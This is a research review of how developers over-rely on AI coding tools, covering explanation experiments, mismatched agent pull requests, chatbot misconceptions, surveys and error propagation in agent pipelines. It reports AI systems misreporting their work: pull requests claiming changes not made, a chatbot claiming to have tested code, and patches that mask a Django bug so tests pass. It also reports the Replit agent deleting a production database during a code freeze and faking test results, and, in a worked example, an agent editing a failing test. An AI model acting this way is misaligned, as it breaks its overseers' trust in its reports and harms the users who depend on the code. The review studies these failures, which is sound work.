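Producing code with the model took about ten minutes less than writing it, and the later search for errors took only 30 seconds more. But participants missed an average of 0.34 more errors each in the generated method. On these figures, the time saved would be lost if each additional missed error took more than about 28 minutes to deal with later. Four errors in one short method is artificially high, and with fewer errors the trade-off would be more favorable to the model.

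The last row suggests that part of the advantage of one's own code was memory rather than understanding. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who has to fix something the same afternoon, but it might matter months later, which the experiment didn't test. Participants who copied more of the model's code, and more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find errors. Oertel and colleagues cite another experiment that found a similar drawback, in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar code library and those with AI help scored lower on a later quiz.

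Participants only partly noticed the difference. Before searching for errors, 18 of 33 rated their understanding of the two methods as equal, and 12 thought they understood their own better. Screen recordings showed no obvious extra checking of the generated code. Ten participants later said they had checked it only superficially, including one who described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". The study didn't control what the chat model explained or whether participants read it, so it can't show whether an explanation would have removed the difference.

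An earlier study does suggest that explanations can help people work with unfamiliar code. For *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding* (2024), Nam, Macvean and colleagues built a tool that used GPT-3.5 to explain selected lines in the code editor. In a 2023 experiment, 32 participants each modified two programs, one with the tool and the other with web search. They completed significantly more sub-tasks with the tool, but were no faster and did no better on a quiz about the code. When professionals and students were analysed separately, the benefit was significant only for professionals. The students seemed to write less effective questions.

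The conditions favoured the tool. The starting programs had no bugs, and the results were charts and 3D images, so anyone could see whether a change had worked. Developers could usually have caught a false statement by the tool by looking at the image, but they would have no image to check when changing, for example, a shipping rule.

### Requirements and the reasons for them

Code and tests may both follow a wrong requirement, as in the shop's pipeline. A model that drafts requirements can also give a reason for each one, for example that free shipping should start above 50 euros because smaller orders lose money. If the requirement is wrong, an analyst who finds the reason convincing may still approve it.

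None of the experiments here isolates the effect of such a rationale. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*. They asked 34 computer engineering students to look for "smells" in the requirements documents of two video games. Smells are signs of possible trouble, such as a vague pronoun, a word like "user-friendly", or two requirements that give conflicting numbers. Each document had about 40 requirements, and roughly half contained a smell. Every student inspected one document alone and the other with ChatGPT.

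Students detected smells less accurately with ChatGPT than without it. ChatGPT didn't significantly affect how long they took or how well they judged which smells were harmful. Students generally improved in the second session, but less if they had used ChatGPT in the first, so early help may have slowed their learning. All students received the documents in the same order, but half used ChatGPT with each document, so a difference in difficulty between the documents can't explain the lower accuracy.

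This is good evidence that access to a model can make novices worse at inspecting requirements, but it doesn't show why. Students may have accepted wrong answers from ChatGPT, been convinced by its reasons for them, or read the documents less carefully. One of the researchers prepared the requirements by extending existing documents and adding flaws, so the students were not judging a model's own requirements or its reasons for proposing them.

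In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 participants made 130 comparisons between their own requirements and a model's revisions of them. They rated the revisions higher for clarity, readability, reasoning and fit with what they wanted. In 43% of the comparisons, they said the revision correctly brought up something they had left out. People are well placed to judge whether a revision of their own requirement says what they meant. But a fluent revision may also persuade them that they had wanted something they never thought about, and a rating can't distinguish that from a need they had left out.

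In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025), evaluators found a model's requirements better aligned with their needs than a human expert's. They also tended to assume that the better-aligned requirements came from the expert. Reviewers who plan to be stricter with a model's requirements therefore need those requirements to be labeled as such.

Researchers have also studied explanations of traceability links, which connect a requirement or a piece of documentation to the code that implements it. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), assessors scored explanations by GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 for correctness and for evidence from the project's own files, using only links already confirmed as valid. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) used another model to grade the explanations, again only for links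 that the first model had identified correctly. Both studies left out false links because a false link has no true explanation to compare with. They therefore didn't test the case where an analyst most needs protection, which is a plausible explanation of a link that doesn't exist.

A few studies come closer to measuring how plausible such text seems. Broccia and colleagues describe an earlier study in which industry experts rated a model's explanations of ambiguous requirements 3.84 out of 5 on average for qualities such as naturalness and usefulness. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025), people often rated human-written explanations as more correct but sometimes preferred the style of generated ones. Neither result shows whether anyone approved a bad requirement because of an explanation.

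*Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026), a review of this literature, helps explain the gap in research on over-reliance. Studies aimed at practitioners have mostly compared requirements written by models with those written by people to see which are better. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to give analysts generated requirements that include known errors and record which requirements they approve.

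### Explanations or just AI?

These experiments answer different questions, depending on what the researchers changed between conditions.

| Study | What differed between conditions | Wrong or flawed work to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | The comment, with the same postcondition | Half of the postconditions |
| Virk and Liu, follow-up | Alternatives beside each step of the explanation | Every analysis |
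| Zi and colleagues | Comments, but the code differed too | Half of the functions |
| Iannone and colleagues | The claimed author of a patch | None |
| Nam and colleagues | An AI explanation tool or web search | None |
| Oertel and colleagues | Whether people wrote, generated or had never seen the code | Errors planted afterwards |
| Broccia and colleagues | Whether people could use ChatGPT | About half of the requirements |

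The last three rows concern the effect of having AI available. The result for requirements matters when deciding whether to give junior analysts a chat model, whatever its cause. It offers little guidance on designing the tool's explanations, because removing them might leave the harm unchanged.

Only the experiment in the first row compared the same output with and without an explanation. Its results give no support to the idea that describing a check in English helps programmers judge it, and some support to the worry that an incomplete description makes them overconfident. The comments described what a postcondition checked but never why it was right, so the experiment did not test the persuasive part of an explanation, such as an agent's statement that it took a limit from the shipping policy.

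## Pull requests, conversation records, incidents and surveys from working software teams

Participants in experiments know that someone is studying them, and they judge errors that researchers chose. Records of real work avoid both problems, but they rarely show which outputs were wrong. Researchers therefore have to rely on signs that a program can detect in thousands of cases, such as a pull request description that mentions tests when no test file changed.

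### Descriptions that don't match the change

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for such signs in 23,247 pull requests written by five coding agents. All of them came from popular open-source projects, whose maintainers had already merged or closed them. Each description received a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for how well it matched the change:

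$$s = 0.3\,s_{\text{scope}} + 0.4\,s_{\text{files}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{task}}.$$

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code that changed. The files part checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, actually changed. The task part checks whether the wording suits the request's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature". The files part has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence of a mismatch. To choose a cut-off, two of the researchers judged 600 requests by hand, with close agreement. They settled on 0.61, and any score below that counts as a clear mismatch.

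If each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, the weights determine which faults are flagged. Suppose the shop's agent writes "Adds free shipping from 50 euros, with tests" but changes no test file. If the other two parts are perfect, the score is 0.6, just low enough for a flag. A complete failure on scope alone, or on task alone, gives 0.7, which is too high for a flag.

The agent's false statement about `total > 49`, that "smaller orders still pay for shipping", would also go undetected. It doesn't mention any kind of file, is about the right length for a small fix, and reads like a bug fix. It could score close to 1, because the score measures how closely a description resembles a change, not whether its statements are true.

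| Agent | Clear mismatches | Accepted, if mismatched | Accepted, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 31 of 682 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 406 of 23,247 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

The researchers also sorted 432 partly or clearly mismatched descriptions by type of fault. The most common, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text.

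The true share of mismatches is probably higher than 1.7%. In the 600 requests judged by hand, 74.2% of the score's flags were correct, but it flagged only 54.8% of the clear mismatches (its recall). At those rates, about 301 of the 406 flags are correct and about 550 requests are clear mismatches, or 2.4% of the total. Even 2.4% may be too low, because the researchers spread the 600 requests across the range of scores. High-scoring requests therefore probably made up a smaller share of the sample than of the full collection, so each mismatch that the score missed in the sample could stand for many more. The 1.7% also leaves out partial mismatches.

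Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched requests and 80.0% of the rest. Most of that gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched requests and had only 8 of them accepted. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% and 82%, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. Gong and colleagues found that mismatched requests still did worse after they adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they could not adjust for the quality of the code.

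Many of Copilot's pull requests may have been unfinished. In 74% of its mismatched descriptions, Copilot claimed changes that did not exist. The researchers advise reviewers to look for an empty diff or for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer can reject such a request without reading code because there is nothing to merge.

The low acceptance rate therefore suggests that reviewers notice crude mismatches, or at least turn down the unfinished work that comes with them. It doesn't show whether they notice subtle ones. A request with a false claim about an order of 49.50 would be among the 22,841 that the score did not flag, and projects accepted four fifths of those. In *ExplainBench*, false reports of success were common when a patch had failed.

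Mismatched requests that projects accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 hours of waste per request. But these mismatched requests had fewer reviews and comments on average, so much of the extra time was probably spent waiting.

Many of the requests also had no recorded review. Requests without a clear mismatch averaged 0.74 reviews each, so at least 26% had none, since every reviewed request has at least one. Mismatched requests averaged 0.42, so at least 58% had none. Somebody may still have read these changes without leaving a review, especially the developer who gave the agent the task.

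### What users think the assistant has done

For their study of users' misconceptions, O'Brien and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with a free chatbot, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could only read and write text. It could not open a web page, run a program or remember an earlier conversation, so a user who asked it to do one of these things may have misunderstood what it could do.

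In the first version of the study, from October 2025, the researchers read 500 randomly chosen conversations about Python and flagged 50. They often disagreed about the labels, partly because users' wording was ambiguous. Someone who asks whether a program "works" may expect the chatbot to run it, or may just want an opinion. For a revised version, the researchers kept only eight misconceptions that were easier to recognise. Language models screened 11,429 conversations for possible cases, and the researchers checked the candidates by hand. After they removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 candidates remained. Of these, 450 contained at least one of the eight misconceptions, or 3.9% of all the conversations screened. The true share could be higher, because the screening could miss cases.

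In 221 conversations, the user seemed to expect the chatbot to read a web page or another online source. In 85, the user treated it as a calculator, and in 84 the user asked it to run code or give the code's output. The chatbot sometimes responded as if it had complied when it had not. When one user asked the chatbot to test its code before submitting it, the chatbot replied that it had tested the code on another website.

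Another user gave the chatbot eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a suitable program, followed by the program's supposed output, two sets of four numbers. Each set included a number that wasn't on the user's list, a 6 in one and a 14 in the other. A user who checked only the addition would have missed this, because both sets do add up to 389.

The chatbot explicitly said it couldn't do something in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations. The share was 62.9% when users wanted an image or other non-text output, 35.7% when they wanted code run, and 25.3% when they wanted it to use the internet. The researchers counted phrases such as "I cannot", so they missed vaguer admissions. Even so, the chatbot said this least often when a false answer was easy to write, since it can make up the contents of a web page in text, while a missing picture is obvious.

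Users may learn only from failures they can see. The researchers used internet addresses as a rough substitute for individual users. Of the 144 addresses from which someone expected the chatbot to have internet access, 26 showed the same expectation in another conversation. None of the 62 addresses with a request for non-text output had another such request in a later conversation. But users who were openly refused non-text output may also have stopped using the chatbot, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

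Many current assistants can browse the web and run code, so some of these expectations would now be correct. But the assistant's statements are no easier to check, because "I ran the tests" may be true in one tool and invented in another, with the same wording in both.

### Asking the model to check itself

The two earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues cite on programmers whose only check is the model's own explanation report something weaker.

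O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 researchers at an American university for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* and read some of their conversations with the tools. Four said they used the model's explanations to check its code. All four also said they ran generated code and looked at the output, so explanations were not usually their only check. An explanation could still settle a particular decision. One researcher chose to use an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". Another asked ChatGPT what it had changed in a new version of some code when they did not want to read it.

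In one conversation, a researcher gave ChatGPT about 250 lines of code that controlled camera data collection and asked for a new feature. ChatGPT returned the program with the feature added, but without the lines that turned the cameras on. The next day, the researcher discovered that no data had come in overnight. Comparing the two versions would have revealed the missing lines. If asked what it had changed, ChatGPT might not have mentioned them.

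Another researcher asked for a program that followed the signal processing steps in a published paper. ChatGPT wrote code that smoothed the data over a window twice as long as the paper specified. It also put the comment "merge close bursts" above code that merged nothing. The program ran, and the researcher noticed neither problem until O'Brien asked about it in the interview. Most of the 14 participants were confident that they could catch errors in generated code. Since O'Brien saw only some of their conversations, these cases can't show how often they missed errors.

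The other study, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources about "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and barely review the code. The sources contained 132 accounts of how people dealt with quality. People skipped testing and review in 48 accounts, trusted the code without checking it in 24, and tested or edited it themselves in 38.

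In another 13 accounts, people left the checking to the AI, for example by relying on the model that had made an error to fix it. Asking for a repair differs from asking for an explanation, but both leave the user without independent evidence. The numbers don't show how common any of this is among programmers, because Fawzy and colleagues looked specifically for accounts of light review and excluded those of experienced developers who had checked the code critically.

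### The Replit incident

In July 2025, an AI coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database, which a live product depends on, while working on a project for SaaStr.AI. Navneet and Chandra (2025) retell the case from other reports in *Rethinking Autonomy*. The user had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and had reportedly repeated instructions eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. It also created 4,000 fictional users and reported false test results. It later wrote that it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic error in judgment".

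Navneet and Chandra say that the agent faked the test results to hide what it had done. The false results are documented, but the motive is an interpretation. The agent's talk of panic is no better evidence of the cause, because a model wrote that explanation after the event and it may not be faithful. Navneet and Chandra warn that such human-sounding statements can give developers a mistaken idea of what the tool is.

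Someone who believed the agent's explanation might respond by rewording its instructions. Navneet and Chandra identify causes that call for different repairs: the agent had direct access to the production database, it had more permissions than it needed, and no person had to approve critical operations. Fixing any one of these beforehand would have made the deletion less likely.

This case shows that an agent can report false test results during real work, and that repeating an instruction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. A single case can't show how often either happens. People heard about this one because the damage was large and visible, but a false test report that hides a small bug may never be noticed.

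The case is also weak evidence of over-reliance, because the deletion would have done the same damage if the agent had reported it accurately. The false test results matter more for tracing errors, because a developer who reads that all tests passed has less reason to look for the step that went wrong and starts looking later. Navneet and Chandra conclude that a record of an agent's prompts and replies is not enough, since the replies may be false.

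### What reviewers say they do

In surveys, reviewers can explain how they decide, which pull request records don't show. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, using matched questions about human and AI pull requests. Most had experience of both, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI pull requests.

| Answer | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
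|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because of an explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
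| Simulate difficult logic mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Of the respondents, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI pull requests, 24.3% the same and 10.9% more. When asked directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI pull requests. The smaller role of explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.074 after correction for multiple tests). Still, if the answers are accurate, fewer than one in ten reviewers treats an explanation as the main reason to approve an AI change.

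Among the 158 respondents who found AI pull requests harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 16% mentioned weak or misleading evidence, such as shallow tests and overconfident descriptions. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." The most common reason, given by 41%, was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project. The shop's free-shipping bug is an example of this problem, because the correct limit was in a policy that the coding agent never saw.

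Other answers suggest that the stricter standard doesn't always mean more checking. Respondents chose about as many ways of verifying difficult logic for AI changes (2.90 on average) as for human ones (3.03). Twice as many relied mainly on their own reasoning to approve AI changes as to approve human ones, yet fewer said they simulated the logic of AI changes mentally. Both could be true if, for instance, reviewers reason from test results. Respondents may also have described how careful they think they should be rather than how they actually review.

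The reviewers also ranked eight activities by how much time they took. Reading the description to understand a change's purpose ranked first for human pull requests and fourth for AI ones. Running the code or exploring its behaviour ranked seventh for human pull requests and fifth for AI ones. This shift makes sense, but four activities still take more of the reviewers' time than running the code, which would expose the mistake at 49.50.

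Nobody reviewed a pull request as part of the survey, and Rahman and colleagues warn that what people report may differ from what they do. They sent invitations to several thousand addresses and advertised on LinkedIn. People with strong opinions about AI code may have been more likely to answer, which would exaggerate the distrust.

### Depending on tools without trusting them

De Souza Santos and colleagues surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries for *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) and found similar caution. Most would not use generated code in a live product without human review. But about half often turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues, and a clear majority said they often relied on one instead of engaging with coworkers or meetings. Asked how they would manage without these tools, one participant answered,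 "I would wait until the LLM was available again."

De Souza Santos and colleagues call this pattern overreliance. A developer who asks the model about the shipping limit, and never opens the policy or asks whoever wrote it, has nothing to compare the answer with. This differs from accepting wrong output, since the answer may well be right.

The same survey shows why answers to fixed questions should be interpreted carefully. It asked ten questions about addiction-like behaviour, such as failing to cut down, and on most of them more than half of participants chose "Often" or "Very Often". Yet when participants described a day without the tools in their own words, few mentioned distress. 45 expected work to be slower or take more effort, and 35 expected little or no effect. The researchers regard the survey as exploratory and don't present its percentages as estimates for the profession.

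*Bug Detective and Quality Coach* (Buono, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes six design workshops on what developers want from their tools. The paper calls all 58 participants developers, but 40 were students and 18 were professionals. Participants wanted a bug-finding tool to interrupt them only for critical problems and to show how confident it was. Their trust depended on the tool's timing, how much control they had, and how clear its explanations were, although a false explanation can be as clear as a true one.

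Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues surveyed 860 Microsoft developers for *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026). The developers asked for records of where an output came from, signals of uncertainty, and limits on what a tool may do, all of which would be harder to fake with good prose. These requests are sensible, but the survey doesn't show which features would lead to better decisions. In the experiment with layouts of a model's reasoning, people didn't find the most errors with the most popular layout.

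### Why people who distrust AI accept its mistakes

Programmers seem more cautious about AI code in surveys than in experiments. Most reviewers say they are wary of it, yet the programmers who judged postconditions accepted 51% of the wrong ones. Similarly, in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, which Fawzy and colleagues cite, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, while about 46% distrusted the code. Using a tool one distrusts can be reasonable if it saves enough time and somebody checks its work, but accepting half of its errors is harder to justify.

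Some of the gap probably exists because programmers exaggerate how carefully they review code. Careful review is part of their professional image, and few people like to admit that they approved a change after a glance. The pull request records are consistent with this, since at least a quarter of the agents' requests had no recorded review. Rahman and colleagues also cite repository studies in which many agent-written requests received no human review. But exaggeration can't explain the postcondition experiment, in which people knew that their task was to find mistakes and still missed half of them.

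A better explanation for that result is that distrust makes people reject more of everything without helping them tell right from wrong. In the experiment, programmers accepted 73.9% of the right postconditions and 51% of the wrong ones. Suppose they became suspicious enough to accept only 25% of the wrong ones, without getting any better at spotting errors. The standard statistical model of such judgements assumes that how convincing right and wrong items seem follows two overlapping bell curves with different averages. Under that model, the programmers would accept only about 48% of the right postconditions.

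This reviewer would let through half as many errors but reject more than half of the good work. Few teams could work that way for long, so even a sincerely suspicious reviewer is likely to go back to accepting most changes. The calculation also shows how people can honestly report distrust and still accept many mistakes.

Over half of the reviewers said that reasoning through the critical cases most often convinced them to approve an AI change, but this works only if they think of the right case. In the think-aloud interviews, programmers mostly built a failing example only after they suspected a problem. A reviewer who reasons through orders of 40, 50 and 60 euros will still approve `total > 49`.

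General distrust may also have little influence on a decision about a particular piece of code. Rahman and colleagues summarise three experiments that tested the effect of telling people who or what had written it. In one, 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes when the changes were labelled as machine-written. In another, 28 students inspected and repaired code differently when they knew that a language model had produced it. In the largest, the label had no clear effect on whether 385 developers accepted a revision, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

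These results are mixed and come from different tasks, but they suggest that knowing the author matters less than being able to follow the code. They also fit the order of a review. The survey question about trust concerned reviewers' expectations before they inspected the code in detail. By the time they decide, they have read a confident description and tidy-looking code, and both may have changed their minds.

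The experiments could also make developers look worse than they are at work. At work they can run the tests, look at related files and ask a colleague, and nearly two thirds of the reviewers said they run or inspect tests when an AI has written difficult logic. But a reviewer may also face a change of several hundred lines, while a postcondition is only a few lines long.

No study here compared the same developers' stated distrust with the number of errors they let through, so the size of the gap is unknown. The strongest direct evidence is for limits in people's ability to spot errors, because the postcondition experiment measured this with known mistakes. Developers probably exaggerate too, but project records can't show how much, because a reviewer who reads a change carefully and approves it without comment leaves the same record as one who never opened it.

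## How errors pass unseen from one pipeline step to the next

In the shop's free-shipping pipeline, one reworded sentence in the first handoff led to a wrong rule that passed every test. A longer example shows what can get lost at each later handoff.

### A discount rule in five steps

Suppose the owner of the online shop writes, "Orders over 100 euros get a 10% discount." An order of exactly 100 euros should cost the full 100 euros. A pipeline of five agents turns this message into a requirement, a plan, code, tests and a closing report. The first agent's reasoning trace contains the sentence "Free shipping includes its limit, so this discount probably does too." In the requirement it passes on, the agent leaves out "probably" and presents its guess as fact.

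| Step | What it hands on | What gets lost | What the closing report shows of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "Orders of 100 euros or more get a 10% discount" | The owner's word "over", and the agent's doubt | The restated rule |
| Plan | "The owner wants to include orders of exactly 100 euros" | The fact that an agent guessed this | Nothing |
| Code | `total >= 100` | Any link to the owner's message | The new behaviour, in words |
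| Tests | New tests at 99, 100 and 150 euros, all passing | An older test expected full price at 100 and failed, so the agent changed its order to 90 euros | "All tests pass" |

The last agent then writes:

> Orders of 100 euros or more now get a 10% discount. All tests pass, including one at exactly 100 euros.

Both sentences are true. A reader learns from them which rule the shop now applies and that the code passes its tests, but not that the owner asked for a different rule or that an older test caught the difference. The diff shows the edited test, but a reviewer would need the owner's message to know that the old version was right.

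### Lost doubts and hardened guesses

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, explain why doubt disappears at the first handoff. An agent may find two readings almost equally likely, but the handoff can carry only one, so the next agent receives the same sentence whether the first was nearly undecided or nearly certain. The next agent can still judge that the sentence looks risky, but it can't recover the alternatives the first agent considered.

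In small experiments by Shi and colleagues, models that received another model's output were less overconfident when it came with a signal of uncertainty. The researchers would like agents to pass on part of the model's internal state, which many commercial tools don't expose. They accept that a written note can be enough when the doubt is simple, as in "Unclear whether 100 itself counts."

The plan makes matters worse by presenting the guess as the owner's wish. One way that teams of people and agents fail, according to *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026), is that a proposal nobody has accepted becomes an authoritative fact. *AgentAsk* (2025) compares such errors to a faulty spreadsheet formula that spoils every chart that depends on it, and recommends asking about the source at the handoff. A one-line question to the owner would have settled the discount rule, but once the plan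 attributes the rule to the owner, later agents have no obvious reason to ask.

### What five steps at 95% add up to

If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and no step repairs another's mistake, the whole pipeline is right only 77% of the time:

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

*Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking handoffs, treats this sum as useful only for intuition. Errors aren't independent because later agents reuse earlier output. They may build increasingly coherent work around an early mistake, which makes it more damaging and harder to notice. Dependence can also make the pipeline more reliable than the sum suggests. If all five steps failed on the same difficult 5% of tasks, the pipeline would be right 95% of the time.

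The danger of a long pipeline depends heavily on how often later steps correct earlier ones. Suppose each later step corrects 10% of the wrong work it receives and spoils 5% of the right work. The pipeline is then right 81% of the time. If each step instead corrects 50% of the wrong work, the pipeline is right 91% of the time.

### How often later roles correct earlier ones

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured how errors pass between steps in pipelines with three roles. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer while solving the task, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions covering programming, logic and school or university entrance exams, and compared each role's answer with the answer key.

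| Model | Wrong answers as planner, by question set | Repair rate as executor / critic | Rate of spoiling right answers as executor / critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% to 15.2% | 1.3% / 2.7% | 0.25% / 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% to 22.0% | 10.0% / 3.0% | 0.25% / 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% to 40.5% | 2.3% / 5.2% | 1.3% / 0.9% |

Most of the final errors came from the planner. Across all runs, planners gave 901 wrong answers out of 5,384, and the published accuracy figures imply about 690 wrong final answers. The later roles therefore reduced the number of wrong answers by just under a quarter overall, by about 40% on the exam and programming questions but only 9% on the logic questions.

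Unlike the agents in the discount example, each of these roles also saw the original question, so a critic who disagreed with the planner could go back to it. The agent that tests the discount has only the restated rule, so even a careful one would find nothing to correct.

Barrak also compared a simple pipeline with an "accountable" one. The simple pipeline passed on only the question and a one-letter answer. The accountable one checked each output, passed it on in a fixed format, and recorded which role had introduced, repaired or spoiled an answer. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. With GPT-4o in all three, accuracy on the exam questions rose from 57.4% to 77.2%. On the logic questions, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.8.

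The records themselves probably didn't cause the large gains. As planner in the accountable version, Claude answered 96.1% of the programming questions correctly before any handoff, compared with 53.5% on its own. Most of the improvement was therefore present at the first step, and the new instructions or answer format are a more likely cause. Barrak could use the records to see which role had gone wrong, but only with an answer key. The accountable pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model.

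### Tests written from the same misreading

Tests are the usual protection against a wrong step, but they don't help if they are based on the same mistake. Suppose a pipeline misreads 5% of requirements. Independent tests that catch 80% of the misreadings reduce the error rate to 1%. Tests written from the misreadings leave it at 5%, because they check that the code matches the misreading.

Many real cases fall in between. Let $m$ be the share of requirements that the pipeline misreads, $s$ the chance that the test's author makes the same mistake, and $d$ the chance that a test without that mistake catches the error. Then

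$$\text{share of requirements with an undetected error} = m\,[\,s + (1-s)(1-d)\,].$$

If a separate agent rereads the owner's message but makes the same mistake half the time, 3% of requirements end up with an undetected error. The second agent may well repeat the mistake if it runs on the same model as the first, because such agents tend to share blind spots, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

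Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much faulty code affects the tests that a model writes afterwards. They asked five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to solve Python tasks, and kept faulty programs whose errors were hard to expose. The same models then wrote tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty program or in a new one with only the task description. Tests written in the new conversation caught about 25% of the faults, while tests written in the original conversation caught about 14%.

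The conversation with the faulty code also included the task description, but the models seem to have made little use of it. In a related comparison, adding the description to a prompt that already contained the code raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points. Telling the models to reason step by step, or to check their tests with a list of questions, didn't close the gap in detection. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when told to check its work and 4,374 when given only the description, yet the smaller set caught more faults.

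The two sets of tests also ran similar shares of the code, so coverage doesn't explain the difference. Konstantinou and colleagues think it comes from the expected results. Tests written with the code in view often exercised the faulty behaviour but checked for the wrong output, like the new discount test at exactly 100 euros.

At these detection rates, a pipeline that misreads 5% of requirements would let through errors in 3.75% of requirements with tests written from the description, and in 4.3% with tests written after the code. Both figures are well above the 1% in the first calculation. The researchers chose faults that were hard to expose, so tests would probably catch more of the errors in everyday work.

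Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed LLM-generated tests over time. They planted small faults, such as swapping one comparison operator for another, in 145 pull requests from three large Python projects. They kept only the faults that each project's own tests missed but some other test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code.

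Of the 16,416 resulting tests, 2,482 (15%) passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so fixing the fault would make them fail. Only 626 (4%) exposed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. Most of the others passed on both versions or failed on both. In one case, the fault made a function raise an error whenever a user relied on the default settings, and the generated test passed only if that error occurred.

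Test generators commonly make this worse by accepting a test only if it passes on the current code. That rule would have discarded the 626 tests that exposed a fault. The model also had only the old code, the new code and the difference between them, with no statement of what the code was required to do. Results from other designs are less lopsided. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that 3.84% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code treated the buggy behavior as correct, while 2.98% caught the bug.

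Tests that protect a fault tend to stay in a project. When Charoosaei and colleagues replayed the projects' later changes, between 83% and 91% of these tests, depending on the project, still protected their fault at the end. Suppose the shop's owner notices the mistaken discounts a year later and a developer corrects the condition to `total > 100`. The test at exactly 100 euros will fail, and the developer may conclude that the correction broke something.

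### Repairs that cover the symptom

In the discount example, only the older test in the pipeline still checked for the right price, and the agent stopped it from failing by changing the order to 90 euros. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, from November 2026, describes a real patch that hid a symptom without any change to the test.

Django, a framework for building websites, had a bug in its flush command. Programs often collect text and send it in batches, and a flush command should send whatever is waiting, but Django's did nothing. An agent running on a Qwen model left the command broken and instead made every write operation flush automatically. The official test writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, and then checks whether any flush took place. The writes had triggered one, so the test passed and the agent reported the bug fixed.

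Clearing the record of flushes after the first write exposed the problem, because a later call to flush did nothing. The patch also caused a new error with outputs that accept text but don't support flushing. Another model, Devstral, fixed the command properly and got the same result on the official test, so a reviewer who compared only test results would have thought the patches equally good.

Agents can also claim success without any test result. In another case from the same study, an agent's edit stopped the test program before it reached either of the two requested tests, but the agent still claimed a fix. If a later step received only that claim, it could not detect that the tests had never run.

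Even a correct verdict can come with a wrong account of the evidence. In a further experiment, two models read records of checks and reported the outcome. All 122 verdicts they gave were right, but more than a fifth of the reports were inaccurate. Sixteen misstated a fact, and another 11 claimed more than the checks had covered. The study used small open models and cases chosen to expose particular problems, so it can't show how common either fault is in everyday work.

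### When a failing run is already lost

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied when agents' errors begin and when they become visible. They collected 3,843 runs on command-line tasks, such as setting up software or repairing a repository, and analysed the 1,794 that allowed a fair comparison. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, produced these runs, and 1,184 of them failed. A model drafted the labels, then two people read each failed run and decided the final labels.

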